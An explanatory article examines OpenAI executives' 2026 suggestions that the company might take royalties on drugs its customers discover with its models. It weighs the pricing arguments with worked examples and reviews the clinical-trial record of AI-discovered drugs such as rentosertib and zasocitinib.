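# OpenAI's proposal to take royalties on drugs discovered with its AI

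## What Friar and Altman said about a share of drug sales

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, charges for its AI models by subscription and by usage. In January and February 2026, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, each raised the possibility that when a customer discovers a drug with the company's models, OpenAI might also take a share of what the drug earns. Altman said in February that OpenAI had no such arrangement with anyone.

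A royalty is a percentage of a product's sales that the seller pays to someone else under a contract. For example, the drug company AstraZeneca held a right to 3% of worldwide sales of Zoryve, a skin treatment from Arcutis Biotherapeutics. In September 2026, Royalty Pharma, which buys such rights, agreed to pay AstraZeneca $100 million for that right. A license is permission to use someone else's patent, software or other intellectual property (IP) on agreed terms. People often confuse the two terms because licenses are commonly paid for with royalties. The distinction matters here because Friar used "license" for two arrangements that run in opposite directions.

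A drug goes on sale only after a long series of tests. Researchers first look for a target, usually a protein that plays some part in the disease, and then for a molecule that blocks the target or makes it more active. They test the molecule on cells in a dish, then on animals, then on people. A speaker in a podcast transcribed on Podchaser gives the usual order of the human trials: phase 1 for basic safety and dosing in volunteers, phase 2 for a first sense of whether the drug works, and phase 3 to confirm that it works and is safe. Phase 3 needs many patients. The company then takes its evidence to regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, who decide whether it may sell the drug. Most candidates fail at some stage, and those that succeed commonly take about ten years. Anyone who accepts a royalty on a newly discovered molecule as payment will therefore probably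 receive nothing, and would have to wait years for any money.

### Friar's post, podcast and panel

The earliest and vaguest statement was Friar (2026), *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, which OpenAI published on its website on 18 January. It describes how the company added new kinds of pricing over time. OpenAI began with subscriptions, which charge the same amount each month regardless of use. For businesses, it then added usage-based pricing, which charges by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. A laboratory that runs a model on ten thousand molecules pays for all ten thousand runs, even if none of the answers is useful.

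After discussing advertising and shopping, Friar wrote that AI was moving into scientific research, drug discovery, energy systems and financial modeling, and that new ways of charging would follow: "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." Under outcome-based pricing, the customer pays only when the AI produces a result that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as resolving a customer-service query without human help.

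That sentence caused most of the trouble that followed. Friar wrote "will", which sounds like a decision, but she named no percentage, kind of customer or date, and drug discovery was one of four fields she mentioned. The post also blurs the difference between charging for use and charging for outcomes. Friar described spending on OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software, as growing "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". But API customers pay for use, whether or not they get good outcomes. Their bills and outcomes will rise together if they get more good outcomes by running the models more.

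Friar was more specific the next day on the OpenAI Podcast episode *State of the AI Industry* (2026), where she appeared with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in the company. The host asked how OpenAI decides how much computing capacity to buy, and her answer moved from data centers and products to ways of charging. She described a progression from one subscription to several, then software pricing for businesses, credits for customers who want to pay more to get more, and perhaps commerce and ads. About fifteen minutes into the episode, she said that in the longer term she liked the idea of licensing OpenAI's technology to a customer. The customer would have a breakthrough, and then "that drug takes off and we get a license portion of all its sales."

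Business Insider's *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints* quotes the phrase as "licensed portion", which means the same thing. Friar was describing a percentage of a drug's sales, which is effectively a royalty. In this version, OpenAI would license its models to the drug company in exchange for that share. She called it "great alignment for us with our customer" and counted it among the options that would let her keep paying for compute, the computing capacity behind the models. The blog post had said "will", but the wording on the podcast was more tentative, with "would we do licensing models" and "if we licensed our technology".

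Later that week Friar attended the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term* lists her on a panel with executives from the asset manager BlackRock, the Emirati AI company G42 and CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI. Jessica Lessin, who runs the technology news site The Information, moderated. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026) reports that Friar defended advertising in ChatGPT at a session on Wednesday 21 January, probably this panel.

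Amir Efrati reported the panel for The Information. Friar now called the idea "value sharing" and again used a drug as her example, but this time she said OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered" with its technology. Read literally, this reverses the podcast version, because the drug's owner would be licensing the drug to OpenAI, with some right to make it, sell it or pass that right on to others. Friar probably didn't mean that OpenAI would start making drugs. Efrati interpreted her remark as describing a profit-sharing stake in whatever financial gain the AI creates for customers.

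That explanation adds another version, because a share of profit and a share of sales can be very different sums. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug sells $500 million in a year and costs its maker $450 million to produce, market and support. Three percent of the sales is $15 million, while three percent of the profit is $1.5 million. A share of profit would be nothing in a year when the drug loses money. A speaker on a panel can confuse the two without noticing, but the parties to a contract have to specify which one they mean.

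### The alarm over ownership

Many people took Friar to mean that OpenAI would lay claim to their work. Efrati's headline, *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers' AI-Aided Discoveries*, was more definite than his text, in which Friar "suggested" what the company "could, for instance" do. The newsletter AI Breakfast ran the headline "OpenAI wants a cut of whatever you build with its AI" and said that OpenAI was testing such a pricing model, though Friar had not mentioned a test.

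On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, jpster started the thread *OpenAI to Take a Percentage from Customer AI-Assisted R&D Outcomes*. One participant listed what might be at stake: candidate drug molecules, new alloys, chip designs, and even products that startups build on ideas from an AI. "This will tank adoption in high tech fields that live and die by IP," the participant added. Another asked how OpenAI could enforce such a claim at all. A third thought everyone was misreading the company, and that the idea was a joint venture with an industrial partner, which would happen only where both sides found it attractive. Infinity Compliance's *A finder's fee for success you found yourself*, a reposted newspaper column, reported "a mild sense of panic" among people who had seen Friar's post.

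Kevin Weil responded for OpenAI. Cisco's *Discovery & AI* lists him as vice president of OpenAI for Science, the company's effort to build AI for researchers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, Weil wrote on X that Friar had been referring to large organizations' interest in licensing or IP-based partnerships. He said OpenAI was open to creative ways of working with them, but "that's not something we're doing today." He added that any future arrangement would be a custom agreement with a company and "not something that would impact individual users".

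Weil's reply matches the view of the third participant on Hacker News, and it fits how royalties work, since OpenAI cannot collect a percentage of a drug's sales from a company that never agreed to pay one. But the reply narrowed Friar's post more than it explained it, because she had not limited the new charges to large organizations or individually negotiated contracts. In *OpenAI's real IP play*, a column for the London business newspaper City AM, Armstrong accepted that OpenAI had no plan to take a cut from everyday use, and thought the panic misplaced. He saw a slower danger in terms of service, which are also contracts and which companies often change. A customer whose research has come to depend on one supplier's models is badly placed to refuse new terms. That is a reasonable guess about OpenAI's future bargaining power, but it is not evidence that Friar was announcing a claim on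 anyone's discoveries in January.

### Altman's version

Altman discussed the subject himself on 3 February, in a conversation with Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer, at the company's AI Summit in San Francisco. It again came up in a survey of ways to make money. According to Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman on the Biggest Capability Overhang in AI History* (2026), a set of notes on the 24-minute session, he went through consumer subscriptions, the coding product Codex, an "AI cloud subscription" for businesses and advertising, with partnerships in scientific discovery as the most speculative item.

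Altman imagined OpenAI spending billions of dollars on inference, the work of running a trained model, to cure a disease. Mobile World Live's *OpenAI CEO outlines AI revenue opportunities* has the fullest version of his remarks. He said OpenAI might explore partnerships in which "we pay for that cost in partnership with the drug company" and OpenAI gets a royalty. He added that "This is not something we're doing now", but he expected science at the frontier to become very expensive and said "maybe we think of ourselves as an investor in some of those cases."

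The phrase "some of those cases" limits the proposal. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Altman had in mind work that needs more resources than customers could provide alone. This would exclude drug companies that can comfortably pay for their own use of AI, and it would not apply to most of OpenAI's customers. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026) described the proposal as investing in, or subsidizing, firms that make heavy use of OpenAI's technology to find drugs, and possibly taking a royalty in exchange. In the same article, Altman said that OpenAI had no such partnerships at present.

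Altman also assured customers who only use OpenAI's models through the API that it would not charge them, according to GMT8 Press' *OpenAI digs into the pharmaceutical new battlefield*. Since these customers already pay for what they use, he must have meant that OpenAI would take no share of what they discover. UNN's *OpenAI plans to invest in AI-driven drug development in exchange for royalties* (2026) supports this reading, reporting that ordinary API customers keep what they develop as their own property. This goes a little further than Weil's reassurance, which was for individual users, because it also covers a small biotechnology company with an API account.

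### How the versions differ

The day after Altman spoke, Albergotti (2026) summarized the idea in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, on the news site Semafor, as free software for biotech companies in exchange for royalties on any drugs they might develop. He was sure that drug makers would refuse. His summary is the simplest version of the idea, and it doesn't exactly match any of the original statements.

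| Version | What OpenAI would provide | What OpenAI would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Friar's blog post, 18 January | Its AI, in science, energy and finance as well as drugs | A share of "the value created", by licensing, IP-based agreements or outcome-based pricing |
| Friar on the podcast, 19 January | A license to its technology | A portion of all the drug's sales |
| Friar at Davos, January | Its technology | A license to the drug, which The Information read as a share of profit |
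| Altman at Cisco, 3 February | Some or all of the cost of running its models | A royalty, as an investor would |
| Albergotti's summary, 4 February | Free software | Royalties on any drugs |

The largest difference in the table is over who pays for the AI during the research. Friar did not offer to waive OpenAI's usual charges, so a customer listening to the podcast could conclude that it would pay for access and also give OpenAI a share of its sales. Altman offered to contribute money, but the amount is unclear because "we pay for that cost in partnership with the drug company" could mean either that OpenAI pays the full cost as a contribution to a joint project or that the two companies split it. Bloomberg Law's account leans toward the first reading and GMT8 Press' toward the second. Albergotti's word "free" is accurate only if OpenAI pays the full cost, and his phrase "any drugs" omits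 Altman's limit to projects that the customer could not afford alone.

The pricing terms have blurred in a similar way. PYMNTS classed the whole idea as outcome-based pricing, while Friar's post listed outcome-based pricing beside licensing and IP-based agreements, as if they were separate. Both make some sense. A royalty resembles outcome-based pricing because the supplier earns nothing if the drug fails. But an outcome-based fee is normally due once the AI has done its job, while a royalty is due when the drug sells, years later and for reasons that may have little to do with the AI.

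How much OpenAI would earn from a failed drug depends on the pricing arrangement. In a hypothetical case, a biotech company runs up a $20 million bill for OpenAI's models while looking for a molecule, then takes one into human trials, where it fails in phase 2. Under usage-based pricing, OpenAI keeps the $20 million. Under an outcome-based contract in which the agreed result was a molecule fit for human trials, it gets its fee. Under the arrangement Friar described on the podcast, it gets no share of sales because there are none, but it keeps whatever the company paid for access. If OpenAI had covered the whole bill, on the more generous reading of Altman's offer, the company would owe nothing and OpenAI would lose what it spent running the models.

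If the drug had reached the market, the result would have depended on the rate, but neither Friar on the podcast nor Altman in his reported remarks named a percentage. They also did not say how much work an AI model must do on a drug before OpenAI could claim a share.

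## OpenAI's case for being paid from its customers' results

Friar and Altman gave different reasons for wanting a share of drug sales. Friar argued that OpenAI's prices should follow the value customers get from its AI, and that a share of sales would align OpenAI's interests with a drug company's. Altman argued that some research will cost more than customers can raise alone. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

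### Charging for value

Friar said OpenAI's business model should grow with the value its AI delivers, which she called a "simple and enduring principle", and she presented each change in its pricing as an application of it. OpenAI introduced consumer subscriptions when people wanted a more capable and reliable ChatGPT, and workplace subscriptions and usage-based pricing when they started using it at work. In commerce and advertising, sellers pay because they value reaching people who are about to choose a product. Licensing and outcome-based pricing come last in her account, and only they would make OpenAI's income depend directly on what the customer gained.

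Her remarks on the OpenAI Podcast make the history sound less principled. She said OpenAI started its first subscription because it had launched ChatGPT and "we needed a way to pay for the compute." She also gave an example of charging for value without taking a share of anyone's results. If OpenAI runs its coding product on a faster chip, programmers get answers five times as fast as they expect, and OpenAI can sell them a more expensive subscription. Many businesses do the same, selling a better version at a higher price to the customers who care most about it.

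Friar has a reason to go further in drug discovery, because how much AI a company uses may have almost nothing to do with what the discovery is worth. Suppose a company spends $2 million on OpenAI's models and finds a drug that sells $1 billion a year. The table compares three contracts, ignoring the company's laboratory, trial and manufacturing costs.

| Contract | OpenAI, if the drug sells | Drug company, if the drug sells | OpenAI, if the drug fails | Drug company, if the drug fails |
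|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage-based pricing | $2 million, once | $1 billion a year, after paying $2 million | $2 million | Loses $2 million |
| 1% royalty in place of usage charges | $10 million a year | $990 million a year | Nothing, and it bears the cost of running the models | Owes nothing for the AI |
| Usage charges and a 1% royalty | $2 million, then $10 million a year | $990 million a year, after paying $2 million | $2 million | Loses $2 million |

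Over ten years of steady sales, the royalty would bring in $100 million, fifty times the $2 million usage bill. Friar wants to close that gap. Under usage-based pricing, OpenAI earns the same amount for finding a billion-dollar drug as for finding a molecule that turns out to be useless.

But 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, according to *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), an announcement from the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. If ten companies each spend $2 million and take one candidate into trials, usage-based pricing earns OpenAI $20 million. With royalties instead, OpenAI would get nothing from nine companies and $10 million a year from the tenth, so it would need two years of sales to earn the same $20 million. It would also wait a long time for those sales to begin. OpenAI puts the average time from discovering a target to US approval at roughly 10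 to 15 years. And $1 billion a year in sales is a generous assumption, because most approved drugs sell much less.

Technical progress strengthens the argument from value. According to Rev's transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman said in March 2026 that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and GPT-5.4, roughly sixteen months later. If prices fell as far as costs, the $2 million search would cost $2,000, but the drug would be worth as much as before. A royalty would therefore protect OpenAI's income as improvements to its models lowered the price of a search.

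Altman's preferred answer to falling prices, however, is to sell far more AI. At the BlackRock event he said he wanted to "flood the market" with it. At the earlier Cisco summit, where he proposed the royalty, CRN's *Cisco AI Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him comparing demand for AI to demand for electricity, which depends on the price, and saying that he would like the world to use a great deal of AI.

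The argument from value is weakest where several companies sell similar models. A company would pay no more to find a drug than the drug is worth to it, but competition between sellers can push the price far below that limit. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*, says OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are both continuing to push into science. If Anthropic's model could find the same drug for $2 million and no royalty, a company that accepted OpenAI's 1% royalty would give up $10 million a year and get nothing extra. OpenAI could insist on a share if its model found drugs that other models missed, but Altman does not seem to expect such a lead to last. He told the BlackRock audience that the basic scientific principles behind AI would become common knowledge, though he thought companies would still differ in their infrastructure and in how well their models fit into customers'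 work.

Friar has since given an example of how little of a product's value its seller may collect. She gave it on the podcast *Grey Matter* in September 2026, and 赵 published a Chinese transcript in *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？*. In her example, a company pays an engineer $250,000 a year, and a $12,000 AI tool gives it the output of three engineers. If that means one engineer with the tool does the work of three, the company gains $500,000 of work and pays 2.4% of that for the tool. A 1% royalty is modest by that standard, but a customer will refuse to pay OpenAI even that if another supplier charges no royalty.

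### A shared interest in sales

Friar's alignment argument concerns how each side behaves during the research. Under usage-based pricing, OpenAI earns more when a customer runs its models more, even if the extra runs are wasted. A model that needs ten attempts to find a good molecule brings in more money than one that needs a single attempt at the same price per run. If OpenAI took only a royalty, wasted runs would cost it money, so it would have reason to find the best candidate with as little computing as possible and to warn the customer early if a project was hopeless.

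This works best if the royalty replaces the usage charges. Friar did not offer to give those up, and a supplier that collects both still profits from wasted runs. A small royalty is also a weak incentive. Suppose another $5 million of computing would add $100 million to a drug's expected lifetime sales. That would probably be a good investment for the two companies together, but OpenAI's 1% would be worth only $1 million, so the drug company, with the other $99 million in sales, would have to pay for the computing. OpenAI would need a much larger percentage to have nearly as much interest in the drug as its partner.

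The two companies could also disagree about safety. If regulators withdrew a harmful drug, the seller would lose sales and reputation and might have to compensate patients, while OpenAI might lose little more than future royalties. Until the withdrawal, OpenAI would collect royalties on every sale, including sales to patients the drug harmed. It would therefore have less reason than the seller to want a cautious launch or another safety trial.

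OpenAI and its partner are also likely to disagree about timing. OpenAI has computing bills to pay now and would want the drug on sale quickly. Its partner might prefer to run a longer trial, put the money into a more promising candidate, or drop the drug because it would compete with one the partner already sells. Any of these choices could make sense for the drug company but delay or eliminate OpenAI's royalty. A contract can require the drug company to make reasonable efforts to develop the molecule, but the company may still have good reasons to stop.

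OpenAI and the drug company might agree completely on which diseases to pursue, and patients could still lose out. A percentage of sales is worth most when many people take a drug for years and they or their insurers can afford it. It's worth little for a disease that mainly affects poor people, or for a new antibiotic that doctors keep in reserve. Mahajan and Trefethen write that, similarly, some scientific datasets of great public value may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them. The OpenAI Foundation is responding with more than $125 million in grants, which can pay for work that has value to the public but would earn no royalty.

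### Research that customers cannot afford

Altman's argument is about the cost of computing. If curing a disease takes billions of dollars of it, someone has to commit the money before knowing whether the search will succeed. A small biotechnology company with no products on sale can't do that. OpenAI already has the computing capacity. It may also be able to run the models for less than it charges customers, which would let it finance the search more cheaply than an outside investor paying its prices. A royalty would be its reward for taking the risk. PYMNTS described this as OpenAI sharing risk instead of just selling compute.

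This is a better reason for a royalty than Friar's argument based on value, because the drug company gets something it could not otherwise have. A rival offering the same model without a royalty doesn't help a customer who can't pay the rival's bill either. But the argument applies to few cases. A company with a promising program can probably find the $2 million in the example, and would need a partner only if the bill were hundreds of times larger. The argument also fits poorly with Weil's explanation, reported by The Decoder, that the interest came from large organizations, which are the customers least likely to need OpenAI's money.

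OpenAI also has little computing capacity to spare. Friar said on the podcast that a shortage of compute was stopping the company from launching products and training models, and at the BlackRock event Altman described OpenAI as "always" short of capacity. While that remains true, OpenAI cannot sell the computing it gives to a drug project to someone else, so that computing effectively costs it the full price, and it loses its advantage over an outside investor.

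The two executives' versions conflict. Friar counted a share of drug sales among the ways to keep paying for compute. Altman's proposal would use up compute first and might bring in money a decade or more later, so for the first several years it would worsen the problem Friar was trying to solve.

Other investors may be willing to take the risk anyway. Weil has since left OpenAI and founded Warp Sciences, which is building an automated laboratory in the United States for drug chemistry that companies now outsource to China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* that the company raised $215 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed. That is far less than the billions Altman imagined, but more than a hundred times the cost of the $2 million search.

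Computing may not be the scarcest resource either. Mahajan and Trefethen expect many of the remaining breakthroughs against disease to come from combining new models with more observations of the world. Those observations come from laboratories and patients, and a drug company given free computing would still have to pay for both. Altman's argument is strongest for a disease where the data already exist and what is missing is a very large amount of computation.

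### Energy and finance

Friar gave no example of a contract in the other fields her post named. Energy may suit her argument from value better than drugs do. If a power company uses AI to burn less fuel, it can start counting the savings within months, and OpenAI could take a percentage of them. Energy-service companies already do something like this when they install efficient equipment in a building and take payment from the savings on its energy bills. OpenAI and the power company would have to agree on how much fuel the company would have burned without the AI, which is difficult when weather and demand keep changing. A new battery material would be more like a drug, with a patent, a product and perhaps a long wait for revenue.

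In finance, results arrive even faster, and hedge funds already charge their clients a share of profits. But a trading method often stops working once many firms use it. A bank that paid OpenAI a share of its trading profits would probably want a promise that OpenAI would not help rivals find the same method, but OpenAI sells its models to everyone. OpenAI's incentives could also be poorly aligned with the bank's, because if OpenAI took a share of the gains and none of the losses, it would profit from riskier trades.

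### Statements since February

In March, Altman described OpenAI's future differently, saying in the Rev transcript that its business, like that of every other company supplying AI models, "is going to look like selling tokens." He still expected, as he had at Cisco, that models would someday spend billions of dollars on a single valuable problem. But he now compared AI to electricity or water, which people buy "on a meter" and use for whatever they want. An electricity company takes no share of what a factory makes with its power. Altman did not rule out exceptions, and OpenAI could sell tokens to most customers while investing in a few. But a drug company could reasonably conclude from his remarks that it would pay for its AI and keep its discoveries.

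Outcome-based pricing has moved ahead, but the royalty has not. Chang's *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, predicted that companies would focus more on this kind of pricing within twelve months. By August some large customers could pay only when the AI completed a task, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. MediaPost's *OpenAI CFO Outlines Measurement Framework For AI Investments* (2026) reports that Friar presented a new way to measure the value of spending on AI in July. This matters because customers are unlikely to agree to share a gain they can't measure.

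As of early December 2026, none of Friar, Altman or Weil appears to have publicly repeated or withdrawn the drug royalty proposal since February. Altman is still enthusiastic about the science. In an October interview covered by EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026), he said he hoped AI would identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within the next couple of years. He called that an early step, since the candidate would still need testing and review by the Food and Drug Administration.

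## The case that drug makers have no reason to pay a royalty

In his Semafor column, Albergotti argues that a drug royalty won't work because of the testing that Altman said was still to come. He writes that AI can propose large numbers of molecules that probably won't be toxic to people, and that these do better in phase 1 than the ones people come up with. But they are no more likely to win approval, so he concludes that trials, not discovery, hold medicine back. He leaves readers to infer that a company wouldn't give up a share of its sales for the convenience of a general tool that helps with the easy part of the job.

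Albergotti cites Eroom's law to show that trials are the obstacle. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, because Moore's law describes how computer chips kept improving for the same money, and drug development has gone the other way. As he describes it, trials keep getting more expensive while their success rates fall. OpenAI treats the slow pace as an argument for AI. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) describes a report in which the company presents AI as a way to design treatments more efficiently.

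Albergotti also thinks the models are still very inaccurate, because the data behind them are sparse and biologists don't know why cells and proteins behave as they do. Scientific Computing World, discussing remarks by the computational scientist Peter Coveney, describes a similar obstacle. It says AI may have sped up the choice of drug candidates but has had little effect on how long trials take or how often they fail.

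This argument has a gap, because a bottleneck in trials doesn't make discovery worthless. If a company can afford to take only five molecules into human trials, another thousand of the same quality are worth nothing to it, but five better ones are worth a great deal, and the high cost of trials makes them worth more. So Albergotti has a strong case against paying for an AI that produces more candidates, but a weak one against paying for an AI that produces candidates more likely to work. Trial results can show which kind of AI drug companies have.

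### Word and Stephen King

Albergotti compared OpenAI's offer to giving Stephen King free Microsoft Word in exchange for a percentage of the royalties on his next book. King would refuse because Word contributes nothing to the story, and he could buy it for far less than a percentage of a bestseller's royalties or use a free substitute.

The first reason no longer applies if the model supplies the idea. A program that gave King his plot and main characters would be closer to a co-writer, and co-writers often get a share. Some AI systems have done the equivalent for drugs. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company built around AI, used its software to pick the target for its lung drug rentosertib and to design the molecule. A model that summarizes papers for a chemist, or fixes the code that runs an experiment, is much more like Word. OpenAI's general models could be used in either way, even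 within a single project, and it would be hard to separate their contribution from the scientists'.

King's second reason holds however good the model is. OpenAI can't insist on a royalty if drug makers can get equally good models for a flat fee.

The comparison also leaves out Altman's reason for proposing the royalty, though Albergotti quotes it later under "Room for Disagreement". Novelists don't need an investor to pay for a word processor. The closest equivalent to Altman's offer in publishing is an advance, which supports a writer while the book is unfinished. Publishers who pay advances keep most of the revenue, and writers routinely accept those terms.

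### Success rates up to 2023

Albergotti gave no source for his claims about trials, but they match the findings of Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, the first analysis of its kind. A later review, *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, gives the numbers behind their percentages. Jayatunga's team examined the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotechnology companies, which are built around AI, and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. Twenty-four had phase 1 results, and 21 succeeded, or about 87%. Only ten had phase 2 results, and four succeeded.

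Phase 1 results are usually compared with a historical success rate of 40% to 65%. If the 24 compounds were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for their true success rate would run from about 68% to 97%, entirely above the historical range. The phase 1 advantage is therefore probably more than luck. The same calculation for phase 2 gives an interval from 12% to 74%, which is too wide to be of much use to a drug company.

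Jayatunga and colleagues considered the 40% comparable to the industry's past record. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook, a firm that sells investment data, treated it as an improvement because PitchBook puts the current industry average at 29%. But even if AI had no effect and the true rate were 29%, four or more successes out of ten would occur about one time in three.

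The compounds weren't a random sample either. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies use the label "AI-discovered" for anything from a drug that AI helped identify to one that it worked on throughout. Many of the results also came from the companies' own announcements, and companies announce successes more quickly than failures.

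A common explanation for the split between the two phases is that they test different things. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and clears it, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps treat the disease. On this account, AI has become good at designing molecules that are safe and that the body handles well, but it hasn't become better than people at choosing the targets that matter.

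Even if that is right, Albergotti's premises aren't quite consistent. If AI-discovered drugs pass phase 1 more often and do as well as other drugs afterwards, a larger share of them must reach approval. Their approval rate could only be the same if they did worse in the later phases. The table shows what each kind of improvement would be worth. It assumes ordinary candidates pass the three phases 50%, 40% and 60% of the time, and the phases cost $5 million, $20 million and $100 million per candidate. The costs and the phase 3 rate are invented, though phase 3 is by far the most expensive in practice.

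| | Enter phase 1 | Enter phase 2 | Enter phase 3 | Approved | Trial cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary candidates | 100 | 50 | 20 | 12 | $292 million |
| 85% pass phase 1 | 100 | 85 | 34 | About 20 | $275 million |
| 68% pass phase 2 | 100 | 50 | 34 | About 20 | $240 million |

Better results in phase 1 give the company eight more drugs from the same hundred candidates. But it has to pay for many more phase 2 and phase 3 trials, so the cost of trials per drug falls by only 6%. An improvement of the same size in phase 2 cuts that cost by 18%, because more candidates succeed without any additional phase 2 trials. Albergotti is wrong that AI-discovered drugs would be no more likely to reach approval, but close to right about the money, because AI's demonstrated advantage is in the cheapest phase. The table slightly understates how much AI saves because it leaves out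 the cost of finding candidates. The company in the second row needs about five candidates per approved drug, compared with more than eight for the company in the first row.

### New results since 2024

Larger counts have not produced very different results. IQVIA (2026), which sells data and research services to drug companies, found that AI-enabled programs succeeded in phase 2 about as often as others. IQVIA took some encouragement from this, because if AI were only rushing weak candidates through the early stages, they should have failed more often in phase 2. Its sample was small because it included only programs where it could verify the use of AI, and it had too few phase 3 results to analyze.

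Most of these drugs are too new to have an approval record. In *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, presented at a 2026 conference of cancer specialists, Haque and Sai-Palm counted the AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consulting firm IntuitionLabs, reports that they found 117 drugs from 63 companies. Sixty of the drugs had completed phase 1, and only 8 had completed phase 2. The companies had taken a median of six and a half years from their founding to their first phase 1 trial, much longer than stories about molecules designed in months suggest.

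IntuitionLabs found no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of 31 July 2026. The FDA doesn't record whether AI helped to discover a drug, so the date of the first approval will depend on how one defines "AI-discovered", as the candidates in the table below show.

| Drug | Disease | What the software contributed | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | The target and the molecule | Phase 3, announced July 2026 |
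| Zasocitinib | Plaque psoriasis | The molecule, for a target already known | FDA decision due mid-March 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | An antibody, for a target already known | Phase 3, begun December 2025 |
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | The molecule, for a target already known | Abandoned in 2022 |

Zasocitinib is the furthest along, but it is also the drug people are most likely to dispute calling AI-discovered. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with Schrödinger's software, which relies heavily on physics to calculate how molecules will bind to their targets. Someone who reserves the word "AI" for systems that learn from data might not count it. Its target, an enzyme called TYK2 that is involved in the inflammation behind psoriasis, was also already known, and Bristol Myers Squibb sells a TYK2 drug, Sotyktu.

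Zasocitinib's results count against the view that good molecule design helps only in phase 1. Its new owner, Takeda, compared it directly with Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), an older drug with the same target, in a phase 3 trial. According to Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 13.9% on Sotyktu. Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributed the difference to two properties of the molecules, namely how selectively each blocks TYK2 and how long it holds back IL-23, an inflammatory signal.

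The difference may also be worth a lot of money. *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026) reports that Sotyktu's worldwide sales were only $291 million last year, while some analysts think zasocitinib's could eventually reach $5 billion a year if regulators also approve it for other diseases. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Takeda spent $4 billion on the drug. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that discovery doesn't matter to drug companies.

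Takeda, though, bought a molecule, not the use of a tool. Eli Lilly made the same kind of purchase from Insilico, in a deal worth up to $2.75 billion (Tech Brew, 2026). Lilly gets exclusive worldwide rights to particular AI-designed drugs that have not yet reached human trials. It pays $115 million upfront and owes the rest only if the drugs pass agreed milestones. So a drug company will tie most of its payment to success when the seller brings it a drug that nobody else can sell. But an OpenAI customer gets a model that its competitors can use too, and has to find the molecule with its own scientists, laboratories and data.

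Other drugs have continued to fail, including in phase 1. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger stopped work on SGR-2921, a cancer drug, in August 2025 after two patients died from treatment-related causes. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion, another AI-native company, dropped REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, partly because of limited efficacy. An early phase 2 result had looked good, with half of the patients on the high dose having smaller lesions, against 28% on placebo.

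Companies abandon some drugs for reasons that have little to do with whether the drugs work. Bristol Myers Squibb ended development of a drug from the AI company Exscientia in October 2025 during a round of cost cutting. Fortune (2025) attributed part of the slow arrival of AI drugs to large companies' cuts to research spending and uncertainty over tariffs. This is a partial defense of the technology, but it doesn't help the case for a royalty, because an abandoned drug generates no royalties, however good it was.

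### Choosing targets and running trials

If phase 2 mostly tests the target, the best reply to Albergotti is that AI will learn to choose better targets. Rentosertib is the main evidence so far, because AI identified its target, which Insilico Medicine (2026) names as the protein TNIK. The company tested the drug in a phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2. *Redefining drug discovery* says the trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could force out of their lungs in one breath had risen by an average of 98.4 milliliters on the most publicized dose, 60 milligrams once a day, and fallen by 20.3 milliliters on placebo.

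That is a promising result for a disease that normally only gets worse. But the trial split its 71 patients among placebo and more than one dose, so each group's average comes from few people, and 12 weeks is a short time in an illness that lasts for years. Showing that AI picks targets better than biologists do would also take more than one drug. It would take many AI-chosen targets with a phase 2 success rate clearly above the industry's.

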